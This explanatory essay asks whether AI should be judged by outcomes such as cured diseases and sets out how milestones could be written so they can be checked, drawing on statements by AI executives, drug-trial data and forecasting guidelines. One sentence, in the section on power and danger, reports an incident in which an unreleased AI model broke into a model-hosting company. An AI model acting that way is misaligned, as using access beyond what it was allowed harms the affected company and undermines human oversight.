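# Judging AI by Cured Diseases, Prevented Pandemics and a Limited Climate Crisis: Whether to Do It and How to Set the Criteria

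## What is a societal milestone for AI, and why are people asking for one?

A societal milestone for AI is a stated change in the world, such as fewer deaths from a disease, that people propose using to judge whether AI has succeeded. A capability benchmark, by contrast, tests what an AI system can do, such as answer hard chemistry questions correctly. AI companies publish benchmark scores with nearly every new model, but their leaders' promises to the public have mostly been about changes in the world, above all in medicine.

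In August 2026 one of those leaders, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote on X that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, his own included, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He was answering a critic who blamed his warnings about AI for turning the public against it (Fortune, 2026). Amodei attributed the public's mood to a decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the tech industry. He called the claim that AI will cure cancer a cliché that most people think is deceptive, and wrote, "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer" (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also spoke of "early glimmers" in Anthropic's biology work and vowed to avoid empty promises until there were real accomplishments.

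### What the companies promised

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is the most detailed version of the promise. Amodei guesses that more than half of all progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. Ten times the pace for 5 to 10 years gives the essay's central number, 50 to 100 years of progress. He doubts that a hundredfold speedup is possible, because many experiments have to be done in sequence and wait for cells and animals.

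From this he drew up a list of what people might expect: reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, prevention of Alzheimer's, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He wrote that reductions of 95% or more in both cancer deaths and new cases "seem possible". He added that he had not used a rigorous method to make the list and that it would almost certainly prove wrong in its details.

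The 95% cut in cancer death rates would require more than speeding up the present trend. Amodei notes that these rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, they would fall by 64% in fifty years and 87% in a hundred, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years. Reaching 95% in ten calendar years would require a fall of about 26% every year. The claim therefore depends on treatments much better than those behind the current trend. Amodei does hope for these, particularly drugs that stop tumours at their very beginning.

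The essay's 5 to 10 years start only once "powerful AI" exists. Amodei uses the term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He thought this could come as early as 2026 or could take much longer. The forecast is conditional, so anyone who wants to hold Amodei to it first has to settle whether powerful AI exists and, if so, when it arrived.

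Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, spoke about curing diseases with AI at the White House on 21 January 2025, at the launch of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. In the official transcript, Trump's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), Altman talks about jobs and industry until the president asks him about medicine. He then predicts that diseases will "get cured at an unprecedented rate", mentioning "this cancer and that one and heart disease", but gives no date. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, then says that a vaccine against a patient's own tumour could be made in about 48 hours, but he does not say in what year patients could get one.

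Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made the broadest claim. In an April 2025 interview on the television programme *60 Minutes*, he said that "one day maybe we can cure all disease", as quoted by VentureBeat. Business Today (2025) quotes him on the timing: "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not." CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* reports his narrower claim that designing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. Designing a drug faster falls short of curing a disease, but people could check this claim by measuring how long the design takes.

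On 10 November 2026, Anthropic began marketing its shares with a video in which Amodei said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". In *Can AI cure cancer?*, Constantin (2026) compares this with the founders' letter to investors, which is more careful. In the passage she quotes, the founders write of AI "potentially curing" a list of diseases, but they give no deadline and don't mention mental illness. Germany's former health minister Karl Lauterbach called the ten-year timetable impossible.

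The claims in the video are also stronger than those in Amodei's own essay. In 2024 he put heart disease under "improved treatment", expected some rare cancers to persist, and thought damage from existing Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. The condition about powerful AI is missing from the video's widely quoted lines. The video came out less than three months after the vow about empty promises.

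| Promise | Names a disease? | Names a date? | What a checker would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | Several, with a figure for cancer | Only relative to the arrival of powerful AI | Agreement on when powerful AI arrived |
| Altman, January 2025 | Heart disease and unspecified cancers | No | A deadline, and a count of cures per year before and after |
| Hassabis, April 2025 | All disease | Loosely, around 2035 | A firm date, and a meaning of "cure" for chronic illness |
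| Amodei, November 2026 | Four | Yes, before November 2036 | A threshold for "relics of the past" |

The last of these comes closest to something people could check, since the date is fairly firm and health agencies already count deaths from cancer and heart disease. But the word "relics" is ambiguous. In the 2024 essay, Amodei hoped that disease would one day sound to the next generation the way scurvy, smallpox and bubonic plague sound now. Smallpox has been eradicated, but plague still infects people every year. If a cancer became as rare as plague, that would be a triumph, but a critic could still point to the remaining patients as evidence that it was not a relic.

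All four lack a success criterion, a milestone written precisely enough that people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it was met. One example is "In 2036 the age-adjusted death rate from cancer in the United States is at least 50% below its 2026 level, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention." The 2026 level is the baseline, the level or trend to compare against. The year and the named data source are part of the resolution criteria, the written rules forecasters use to settle a question once the date has come.

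### From capability to outcome

A cure comes at the end of a chain that runs from a capability to a tool, then to adoption, to an output, and finally to an outcome, which is a result that matters to people, such as survival or lower emissions. Rentosertib, an experimental drug from Insilico Medicine, has moved further along this chain than most. It is intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* (2026), an unsigned web page that keeps a running count, describes the drug's progress.

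In this case, the capability is that an AI system can search biological data for a protein that drives a disease and propose a molecule to act on it. This becomes a tool when someone builds it into software for drug researchers. Adoption means that researchers use the software and a company spends money on its suggestions. Insilico did this, using AI to pick both the target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule. The output was a drug candidate.

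People often call such a candidate an AI-discovered drug, meaning that researchers used AI to find or design its biological target, its molecule or both. Definitions differ, but rentosertib meets even the strict one, which requires the use of AI for both.

A candidate must then go through three phases of human trials. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II tests for first evidence of an effect, and Phase III tests whether that effect is confirmed in many patients. Rentosertib's Phase IIa trial had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks, and lung function rose by 98.4 millilitres at the top dose. That number is a proxy, which researchers use in place of the outcome because they can measure it sooner or more easily. The outcome would be that people with scarred lungs live longer or better, and 12 weeks is too short to learn much about that. A 52-week Phase III trial with 320 patients began in September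 2026.

Even after a good result there, regulators would have to approve the drug, doctors would have to prescribe it and somebody would have to pay for it, so the chain depends on adoption a second time. Amodei is hopeful about this step, arguing in the essay that medicine has an unusually good record of putting its inventions to use. Other fields may have a harder time. An AI system could forecast the output of wind farms very well, but emissions would not fall if the grid's operators kept burning as much gas as before.

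If rentosertib works, how much credit AI deserves will depend on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without AI. Chemists might have found the same target five years later by ordinary methods, or they might never have looked there. Estimating the difference AI made is called attribution. A clinical trial can't do this, because it compares patients who take the drug with patients who don't, which shows whether the drug works but not whether it would have been found without AI.

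The links also move at different speeds. In his essay, Amodei writes that software can improve in weeks, but cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and a cancer cure may need some minimum time that no amount of intelligence can shorten. He blames part of the delay in human trials on bureaucracy, but more of it on drugs that barely work, because researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. Drugs with large effects go faster. For example, regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. His timetable assumes that AI will produce drugs of that kind, which he thinks could realistically take about a year from start to finish. Extending life is the hardest case because ageing takes decades, so testing a drug against it quickly would require trustworthy biomarkers as proxies.

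### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In 2026 AI proved famous mathematical conjectures. Amodei's essay defines powerful AI partly by its ability to prove unsolved theorems, so a reader could argue that the period his predictions cover, which starts when powerful AI arrives, has begun or at least is about to.

AI had produced no comparable result in medicine. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* reported a count of zero on 25 November 2026. Its strict criteria partly explain this, since the page counts only cures for which AI found both the target and the molecule. But its separate count of AI-discovered drugs approved by the American or European regulator was also zero.

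The records in mathematics and medicine do not contradict each other. A correct proof is already the result a mathematician wants, so hardly any steps remain after an AI produces one, whereas a drug candidate must still be tested in patients. AI's success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that cures will follow soon, and the absence of cures so far is weak evidence that they will not. Capability benchmarks cannot settle the matter, because a model can go from failing a test to passing it without any change in how many people die of cancer. Finding out whether that number has changed requires counting the deaths.

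Anthropic's fundraising also made the question somewhat more urgent, because investors who bought shares on the promise of cures have an interest in knowing how to recognise one. Four days before Amodei's August post, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was telling potential investors its work in health and biology would improve public feeling about AI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pitches Healthcare AI as Answer to Public Skepticism*. In the roadshow video, Amodei linked the cures to permission, saying that the company that gets the risks right will have "the license to operate", in a clip transcribed in *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026). The share sale in November raised about $81 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026) described curing diseases as the company's plan for growth.

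The public has also been asked for something, mainly patience, at a time when many people are wary of AI. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Whether cures would change public opinion is debatable, and some of those who replied to Amodei doubted it.

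At Anthropic's Nasdaq listing, Amodei told the audience about his father, Riccardo, who died a few years before the chance of curing his disease rose to roughly 95%. In an earlier interview, Amodei had put the gap at three or four years. Writing on the day of the listing, Singh (2026) suggests in *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* that shareholders and patients should both ask how much of that time Anthropic can help a scientist save. This measure is appealing because it counts treatments that arrive early as well as those that nobody would otherwise have found. But it is hard to apply, because the time saved is the difference between when a treatment arrived and when it would have arrived without AI, and the second date has to be estimated.

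## Should AI be judged by these outcomes at all?

### The case for

The simplest argument for judging AI by cures is that AI companies promised them. Amodei accepts this standard for his own company. In the post that Willison reproduces, he calls the failure to deliver "totally on us" and tells his critics to raise that failure instead of arguing about marketing.

The public also bears the burdens of AI before the benefits arrive. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that AI would lose "even the social permission" to use scarce energy unless it improved areas such as health, education and public services, TechRadar reported. In many places that permission is already in doubt. Platformer (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. According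 to Data Center Watch, local opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 American projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Both figures show that people now want a reason to accept these burdens, though neither shows that a cure would change the neighbours' minds.

Drug development shows why capability scores cannot replace outcomes as a measure of AI. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes a Nature Reviews Drug Discovery paper that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". AI has become good at identifying drug candidates, but in Phase II those candidates struggle to show that they work, just as conventional ones do. Someone who tracked only how well AI picks candidates would have seen steady success and missed this problem. Venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, and very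 few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase II.

AI advocates also used the promised cures as a policy argument in the September 2026 debate over slowing the most advanced models, saying that a slowdown would delay life-saving medicines. Primack and Rychlewski replied that rhetoric is "no substitute for results". Amodei, who had promised more than almost anyone, supported slowing down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

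Gavin Baker, the investor whom Amodei was answering in August, takes the opposite view. He thinks AI has a reasonable chance of helping to cure most diseases, and that Amodei is lowering that chance because opponents of data centres can use his warnings in their campaigns. *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026) reproduces the exchange in Chinese. Baker may be right, but this kind of argument counts the loss of future cures against caution, so it depends on a forecast. Anyone who makes it should say which cures they expect and by when, and be held to the answer.

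### Outcomes depend on more than AI

Biotechnology investors have good reason to resist judging AI by a simple count of cures. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital told Primack and Rychlewski that the biggest costs in drug development come in Phase II and Phase III. He fears that AI will take over the easy parts, such as statistics and regulatory paperwork, while people will still have to open hundreds of trial sites and enrol the patients. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners wants more biological data and faster regulation. *治好癌症，大家就会相信AI？* (辰辰, 2026) reports that the biologist Keith Robison, replying to Amodei, pointed to the years that testing takes and called the promise to cure most diseases in 5 to 10 years magical thinking, and cruel to patients.

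If a good drug waits three years for regulatory approval, a count of cures will understate what AI can do. That is a fair objection to judging the technology by the count, but a much weaker defense of Amodei's promises, because he knew about the delays when he set his timetable. In a later essay, he proposed ways to streamline the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator, so that it would not hold up a large number of AI-accelerated drugs.

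Institutions don't cause every failure, either. When a drug reaches Phase II and doesn't work, the hospital and the regulator have done their jobs, and the prediction about the drug was wrong. Eli Lilly's chief executive, David Ricks, said in March that many current uses of AI in biology are not much good at the central chemical and biological problems, according to 辰辰. A record of why each drug candidate stopped advancing would help test the objection. If most had no effect, the problem would be AI's predictions. The objection would be much stronger if most worked but ran out of money or were waiting for approval.

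Nadella sets a stricter standard than the investors do. In his Davos interview, summarised in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, he says AI's value lies in its spread through industries and countries and the results there, not in the technology itself. By that standard, an invention that hospitals cannot adopt has not succeeded yet, whoever is to blame. This is demanding for a young technology, since earlier ones often took decades to spread.

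### A few grand milestones miss many small benefits

Most of what people use AI for has nothing to do with curing disease. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) passed $65 billion at the end of July 2026, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. As 辰辰 notes, businesses are paying for help with programming and documents. Presumably most of them think they benefit from it, but those benefits will not appear in cancer statistics.

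Even within medicine, a list of cures would leave a lot out. Constantin reports that Anthropic's founders told investors its work can cut the writing of clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". This could bring a drug to patients slightly sooner without anyone noticing. Moderna and Merck use AI in a Phase III cancer trial to choose targets in patients' tumours. Primack and Rychlewski class this as decision-making for individual patients, so a tally of AI-discovered drugs might not include it.

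A deeper version of the objection is that any dominant criterion favours what it can measure and sidelines the rest, as *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues. The paper is about capability benchmarks, but the argument applies to cures too. One of its examples is AlphaFold2, the protein-structure system behind Hassabis's Nobel Prize, which adapted a type of neural network whose central ideas came out of research on machine translation. In 2014, someone who funded AI only for its contribution to medicine would have had no reason to fund translation research, which became one of the sources of AI's best-known contribution to biology.

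One possible answer is to use many more milestones. StartUp Health (2026), which invests in health companies, proposes dozens or even hundreds of shared goals, such as detecting Alzheimer's earlier, lowering the cost of diabetes and getting discoveries to patients faster. It describes narrow tests as stepping stones to the grand goals. The idea is sensible on its merits, although StartUp Health has companies to promote.

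People can reach a narrow goal without achieving its purpose. Aspen Digital, a technology programme of the Aspen Institute, gives an example from international development. Many countries raised school enrolment to meet global education targets. Yet well before the COVID pandemic, more than half of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries could not read and understand a simple text, and the share is now close to 70%. Small milestones are therefore worth having only if someone keeps checking them against the large ones. A long list of small benefits could also show that AI is useful without showing that it is ending cancer, so it would support a more modest claim than the one the companies made.

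### Harms, access and power

Two of the replies to Amodei's August statement questioned whether a cure would be enough. One was from an OpenAI employee, whom 辰辰 identifies as Angel Brodin. She pointed out that the pharmaceutical industry is still among the least trusted, even though it has given the world vaccines and antibiotics. She wrote that people will judge AI companies on more than results. According to Constantin, the other grounds she gave for judging them include pricing, access, lobbying and who ends up holding power.

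The other reply came from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who argued that the only way forward is to make AI widely available, shared and open. He compared the need for diverse AI to the need for diverse media. TechRadar cited a different reason for suspicion, namely how much the American military, police and intelligence services now rely on AI.

Brodin's example is strong evidence against Amodei's prediction that curing cancer would win back the public's trust. It is weaker evidence against the milestone itself, because antibiotics saved lives whether or not patients liked the companies that sold them. Still, a technology can meet its target and do great harm that the target doesn't measure. Aspen Digital gives the example of the 1793 cotton gin, a machine that separated cotton fibre from seeds. Judged only by cotton output, the gin was a success, and it made cotton the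 leading American export. But it also made slavery more profitable and helped plantations spread across the South.

A careful choice of milestone can deal with part of this. A country's death rate from a disease is a better milestone than a drug approval, because regulators can approve a drug that hardly anyone can afford, but the death rate will not fall much unless patients get the treatment. Death rates can still hide unequal access, so they should also be broken down by income and region. Harms such as job losses or cyberattacks need a separate count.

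AI's effect on the concentration of power is harder to judge by these outcomes. Ma reports that Amodei concedes AI tends to concentrate power, which he attributes to models improving as companies spend more resources on them. He thinks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, mostly move power to whoever owns the most chips. He would rather have rules that constrain the leading companies, while LeCun wants openness. They could still disagree about this even if every cancer were curable, and health statistics could not settle the question.

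### Power and danger without cures

AI could become powerful and dangerous without curing anything. In the August exchange, Baker described an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in required hacking skill but no progress in medicine. Amodei's case for slowing down also depends on what models will soon be able to do, and would be the same if they had never helped a patient. Because software improves faster than clinical trials run, the dangers may grow for long periods without any cures.

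It would be a serious mistake to conclude from that zero that AI is weak. A cure would not show that AI is safe either, since a model that helped to cure a cancer could still help someone build a weapon. Supporters of outcome-based judgement can accept both points, because disease milestones measure benefits, and developers and governments need separate tests for capability and risk.

A missed milestone still matters indirectly to the argument about risk. Many people accept some danger from AI because they expect a great deal in return. If the benefits turn out smaller or later than promised, the same danger becomes harder to justify.

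### What is the verdict about?

People disagree partly because they are judging different things. They may be judging the technology, a company's promises, a policy or the use of public money, and each needs its own criterion.

| Object of the verdict | Question | Suitable criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | Are people better off than they would have been without AI? | A change in an outcome beyond the baseline, with an estimate of AI's share |
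| A company's promise | Did what the company said would happen come about in time? | The company's own words, with a date and threshold fixed in advance |
| A policy, such as slowing the most advanced models | Would another policy have turned out better? | Benefits lost through delay, weighed against harm avoided |
| Public spending | Did the money do more good than it would have done elsewhere? | Improvement per dollar, compared with other uses |

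Suppose that in 2036 the American death rate from cancer is 30% below its 2026 level. The long-standing decline of about 2% a year would have lowered it by 18%. Suppose also that AI accounts for most of the other 12 percentage points. The technology would have been a great success, but Amodei's promise to investors would still have failed, because a disease that kills at 70% of its old rate is not a relic of the past.

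The same result would be little help in judging whether governments should have slowed AI down in 2026. That would require estimating how much a slowdown would have delayed the improvement and what harm it would have prevented. If researchers find a drug a year later, patients generally get it a year later, whether clinical trials take three years or ten. But if there are already more promising candidates than trials can take, a year without better models might delay cures by much less than a year. Researchers could also keep using existing models during a slowdown. Anyone who says that a one-year pause would delay cures by a year is assuming that the lack of better models is what limits medical progress.

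Governments also have to choose a policy before the outcomes exist, so they need forecasts. The record of past promises is useful mainly for deciding whose forecasts to believe.

Even if publicly funded AI lowers the death rate, the same money might have lowered it further if the government had spent it on cancer screening or on helping people stop smoking. But a funder can sometimes wait for results before paying. Aspen Digital describes results-based financing, which ties funding to verified outcomes and has already been tested in health and water projects. A government could buy AI tools for hospitals on those terms.

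### Rival yardsticks

Capability benchmarks are the most established alternative to disease milestones. Lotfi and colleagues, who want the field to rely on them less, still credit them with making progress comparable between laboratories and easy for funders to understand. Benchmarks are also the best of the alternatives for learning what a model might be able to do before anyone has used it, which matters for judging danger. By mid-2026, however, the leading benchmarks were largely saturated, meaning that the best models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could hardly distinguish them. Lotfi and colleagues also cite evidence that undisclosed private testing gave a handful of companies an advantage in public rankings. Even a fairly run benchmark does not measure adoption or its effects.

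Nadella prefers to judge AI by economic growth. In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he discussed what 10% growth in the world economy would mean. He called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to announce that they had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He said that if AI is like the industrial revolution, it should produce similar growth, as quoted in TechRadar's *Satya Nadella says AI is yet to have its Excel moment*. Later that year he told an audience in Seattle that he would say AGI had arrived when the developed world's economy was growing at 10%, according to GeekWire (2025).

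An economy growing at 10% a year doubles in about seven years. At 2%, closer to the norm in rich countries, doubling takes 35. Growth is an attractive yardstick because statistical agencies already measure it and because it includes many small benefits a list of diseases leaves out. But it counts only what people pay for. A cheap pill that replaced years of expensive treatment could reduce health spending while making patients much better off. Building data centres also adds to gross domestic product before they have helped anyone, and the total does not show who receives the income. Nadella's 10% threshold is also so high that AI could halve cancer deaths in an economy growing at 3% and still fail his test.

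Users' valuation measures what AI is worth to the people who use it. Economists can estimate it by asking how much money someone would want to give up a service for a month. This includes the value of free chatbots, which growth figures largely omit. It leaves out people who are affected by AI but don't use it, such as the neighbours of a data centre or a patient who took a drug without knowing that AI had discovered it. People also sometimes put a high value on things that are bad for them.

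Public-interest benchmarks start from what people need. In *Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025), Aspen Digital proposes basing them on the Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets for 2030 that all members of the United Nations adopted in 2015. It looked for goals that the public cares about, that are behind schedule and that AI could plausibly help with. Hunger stood out because ending it was the top priority in an Ipsos poll of 20,000 adults in 28 countries, but only 3.6% of 13,592 AI projects listed for the goals dealt with it. About a quarter dealt with health. This is awkward for the debate about cures, because company leaders chose to promise cures for cancer and Alzheimer's when much of the world might have chosen food.

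Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, makes a similar proposal in The Regulatory Review's *It's Time for Humanity's Best Exam for AI*. His sample targets include three new antibiotics against drug-resistant bacteria within a year, flash-flood forecasts that give six hours' warning with 90% accuracy, and detection of early diabetic eye disease from scans with more than 95% accuracy.

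Most of these are still tests of what AI can do, applied to more useful subjects. Aspen Digital distinguishes benchmarks, which developers use while building a model, from impact assessments, which are done after people start using it. Detecting eye disease prevents blindness only if the patient gets treatment. Frazier's education target comes closer to an outcome because it requires learning plans that raise pupils' results by two grade levels, so somebody would have to measure those results.

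Frazier expects complicated real-world goals to be harder to game than ordinary tests, though the history of school enrolment targets gives some reason to doubt this. He wants an independent consortium to update the goals regularly. He also hopes the exam will supply a steady stream of good news about AI, and suggests that AI companies might help pay for it. Both ideas would put pressure on the examiners to find success. Sceptics would be more likely to believe the results if the consortium found its money elsewhere and published failures as prominently as passes.

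## How is a milestone written so that it can be checked?

Forecasters have worked out rules for writing questions that someone can settle later, and most of those rules also suit AI milestones. Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, includes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's "clairvoyance test" in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*. Question writers have to imagine giving their question to a clairvoyant and consider whether she could look into the future and give a definite answer. "AI will cure cancer" fails because she would first have to ask which cancers, in which patients, and what counts as a cure.

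A milestone needs enough detail that the person checking it has nothing left to ask. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a blog post inviting questions for 2026, starts with "Will Congress do a good job?" and refines it to whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% in the first update of a named newspaper's tracker after 1 December. The refined question specifies an outcome, a threshold, a date and a source. An AI milestone also needs a population, a baseline, a required role for AI, a judge and a rule for near misses.

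### What goes wrong when a part is missing

The first step in writing a milestone is to define the outcome variable, because "cancer deaths" can mean the number of people who die or the rate at which they die. *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* (2025), published in The Lancet, forecasts that annual cancer deaths worldwide will rise by 74.5% between 2024 and 2050, to 18.6 million, while the age-standardised death rate falls by 5.6%. Population growth and ageing would account for most of the extra deaths. If a milestone said only "less death from cancer", a company could cite the lower rate to claim it had been met, and a critic could dispute that by citing the millions of additional deaths.

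Age standardisation removes the effect of a population's ageing from its death rate. Statisticians multiply the death rate *r* in each age group by that group's share *w* of a fixed "standard" population and add up the results: *w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …* The total changes only when the risk of dying at some age changes.

Survival after diagnosis is another possible measure, but it can overstate progress. In the United States, 70% of cancer patients now live at least five years after diagnosis, according to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026). If a scan finds a tumour three years earlier but the patient dies on the same day she would have died anyway, her measured survival increases by three years even though she lived no longer. Jemal, Ward and Thun (2010), in *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer*, prefer death rates partly because this kind of error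 affects them much less.

A criterion also has to specify whose deaths count. The US government set a target of 161.4 cancer deaths per 100,000 people for 2020. Targeted Oncology's *Healthy People 2020 Initiative Demonstrates Progress on the Status of Cancer* reports that the country met the target overall but missed it for men, Black people and people in rural areas. Death rates had fallen more in those groups than in the others, so even the disparity can be presented as either good or bad news.

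People have argued about the baseline for measuring progress against cancer ever since President Nixon launched the "war on cancer" in 1971. The cancer death rate among American men rose from 249.3 per 100,000 in 1970 to 279.8 in 1990, then fell to 221.1 in 2006. The 2006 rate was 21% below the 1990 peak but only 11% below the 1970 rate. Jemal and colleagues see progress from either baseline and attribute the earlier rise mainly to tobacco. Critics used the same records to argue that the war had failed.

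If the baseline is a forecast, the criterion has to name the forecast. *Global, regional, and national burden of 34 cancer groups across 204 countries* uses an earlier round of the data behind the Lancet forecast and predicts 7.84 million cancer deaths in 2050, less than half the Lancet figure. If 12 million people die of cancer that year, that will be 6.6 million fewer than the Lancet forecast and about 4 million more than the other.

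People can also choose which past trend to compare progress with, and someone who wants AI to look good will choose a slower one. American cancer death rates fell by 1.4% a year from 2000 to 2015 and by 2.3% a year from 2016 to 2019, according to the National Cancer Institute's *NCI study outlines opportunities to achieve President Biden's Cancer Moonshot goal*. The American Cancer Society's figure of a 34% fall between 1991 and 2023 works out at about 1.3% a year, well below the 2% that Amodei uses. Over ten years, death rates would fall by 12% at 1.3% a year and by 21% at 2.3% a year.

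Without a threshold, people can call any improvement a success or any remaining death a failure. The American Cancer Society estimates that the decline in cancer mortality since 1991 has averted 4.8 million deaths, and also that 626,140 Americans will die of cancer in 2026. A threshold can also be too extreme. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for forecasters, gives the example of asking when AI could do 100% of jobs, where the answer might depend on a few odd occupations that are hard to automate for uninteresting reasons. Similarly, whether a milestone of "no more cancer deaths" was met would depend on the rarest tumours.

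A promise needs a deadline, because otherwise no one can show that it failed, but its wording can still be unclear. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat (meat grown from animal cells) for under $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant and whether "regularly" referred to the last weeks of 2021 or to any earlier period.

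The required role of AI is the part of a milestone that people most often leave vague. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, hosted the question *Will an AI-designed drug get FDA approval by the end of 2025?*, which required a "significant portion" of the drug's design to be done by "non-human agents". One trader asked what this meant, since many researchers already use some AI and might claim credit for a drug that an algorithm had designed. Under such a rule, the count can range from no new drugs to nearly all of them, depending on whether a sceptic or a promoter is counting.

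Naming a data source prevents many disputes, but the source can fail. Gil recounts a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to comment, so the market settled on "no". Metaculus therefore asks for a fallback in case a source stops publishing.

A milestone that uses a death rate must name the age standard as well as the source. Suppose cancer kills 50 in every 100,000 people under 65 each year and 900 in every 100,000 older people. If 13% of the standard population is over 65, the standardised rate is about 160. If 20% is over 65, the rate is 220, though the risk in each age group is the same. *Evolution of birth-cohort patterns in lifestyle-associated cancer mortality across high-income countries* gives an American rate of 255.5 for 2020, while the official rates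 were 149.1 in 2018 and 142.3 in 2022. Different age standards presumably explain most of that gap.

Someone has to decide whether a milestone has been met. The two people who bet on cultured meat needed an arbiter, who was unsure of the verdict even after giving it. Metaculus does not let people settle questions they wrote, and that is a good rule for AI companies and their critics too. Gil points out that some discretion can help, because a trusted arbiter can follow the intent of a question when its literal wording would produce a silly result.

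The last part is a rule for failure and partial success. *Reduce the overall cancer death rate*, from the federal office for disease prevention (ODPHP), gives the government's current target as 122.7 deaths per 100,000 by 2030, down from 149.1 in 2018. It lists the status as "Improving". By 2022, a third of the way through the period, the rate had fallen about 26% of the way to the target, so it was improving but behind schedule. If AI milestones were judged only by whether the measure was improving, hardly any would ever fail.

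### Two criteria already in use

*Number of Diseases Cured by AI* lists zero cures, and that number will change only when a treatment for a disease meets three criteria. AI must have chosen or designed its target and molecule, a regulator must have approved it for that disease after Phase III, and it must cure patients, with the disease "eliminated or durably reversed". The page explicitly excludes scan-reading software, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised 1,614 AI devices, mostly for radiology. It also excludes predicted protein structures, drugs still in trials and faster laboratory work.

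The approval test is the easiest of the three to defend, since regulators publish their decisions and don't work for the AI companies. Requiring a cure is fair to company leaders who promised cures, but it is too strict for judging whether AI helps patients. Insulin doesn't cure diabetes and today's standard drugs don't cure HIV, yet both turned fatal diseases into manageable ones. Requiring a cure also leaves out vaccines, which prevent disease.

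Requiring AI to choose both target and molecule is harder to justify. If AI designed a drug that cured Alzheimer's by acting on a protein biologists had known about for decades, that cure would not count, and few members of the public would accept that. The rule makes sense only for the narrower question of whether AI can discover a cure more or less from scratch.

The ledger also gives no minimum duration for "durably", no share of patients who must be cured and no definition of a single disease, so leukaemia could count once or several times. It has no deadline, so its count of zero can never become final. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* includes a check for whether a headline claims more or less than the rules beneath it. The ledger's headline covers any cure by AI, but its rules cover only one route to a cure. The ledger does report the 117 AI-enabled candidates that had entered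 human trials by July 2025, so readers can see progress that falls short of a cure.

Manifold's *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA* has a deadline of 31 December 2030 and takes a number as its answer, which makes partial success easy to express. For a drug to count, AI must have causally influenced its final molecular structure, and a publication, press release or FDA submission must document this. The rules exclude drugs for which AI found only the target, drugs discovered before 2010 that AI only re-evaluated, and natural or existing molecules that AI had no part in generating. They also exclude devices and emergency authorisations.

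Much of this is sensible if the question is how well AI does a chemist's work. Excluding old drugs stops companies from relabelling them as AI discoveries. Excluding AI-found targets is more doubtful, because finding the target may be the harder part of treating a disease that nobody understands. Accepting press releases as evidence favours companies that advertise their use of AI over those that don't. The market's rules also allow accelerated approvals, which the FDA can grant based on a proxy measure, so a drug could count before anyone knew whether it helped patients live longer.

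The two sets of rules disagree about several imaginable successes:

| What happens | Ledger | 2030 market |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs a molecule for a long-known target, and the approved drug cures patients | No | Yes |
| AI picks target and molecule, and the approved drug slows the disease | No | Yes |
| AI finds the target, chemists design the molecule, and the approved drug cures patients | No | No |
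| AI picks a new target and an old drug that hits it, and regulators approve this use after it cures patients | Probably yes | No |
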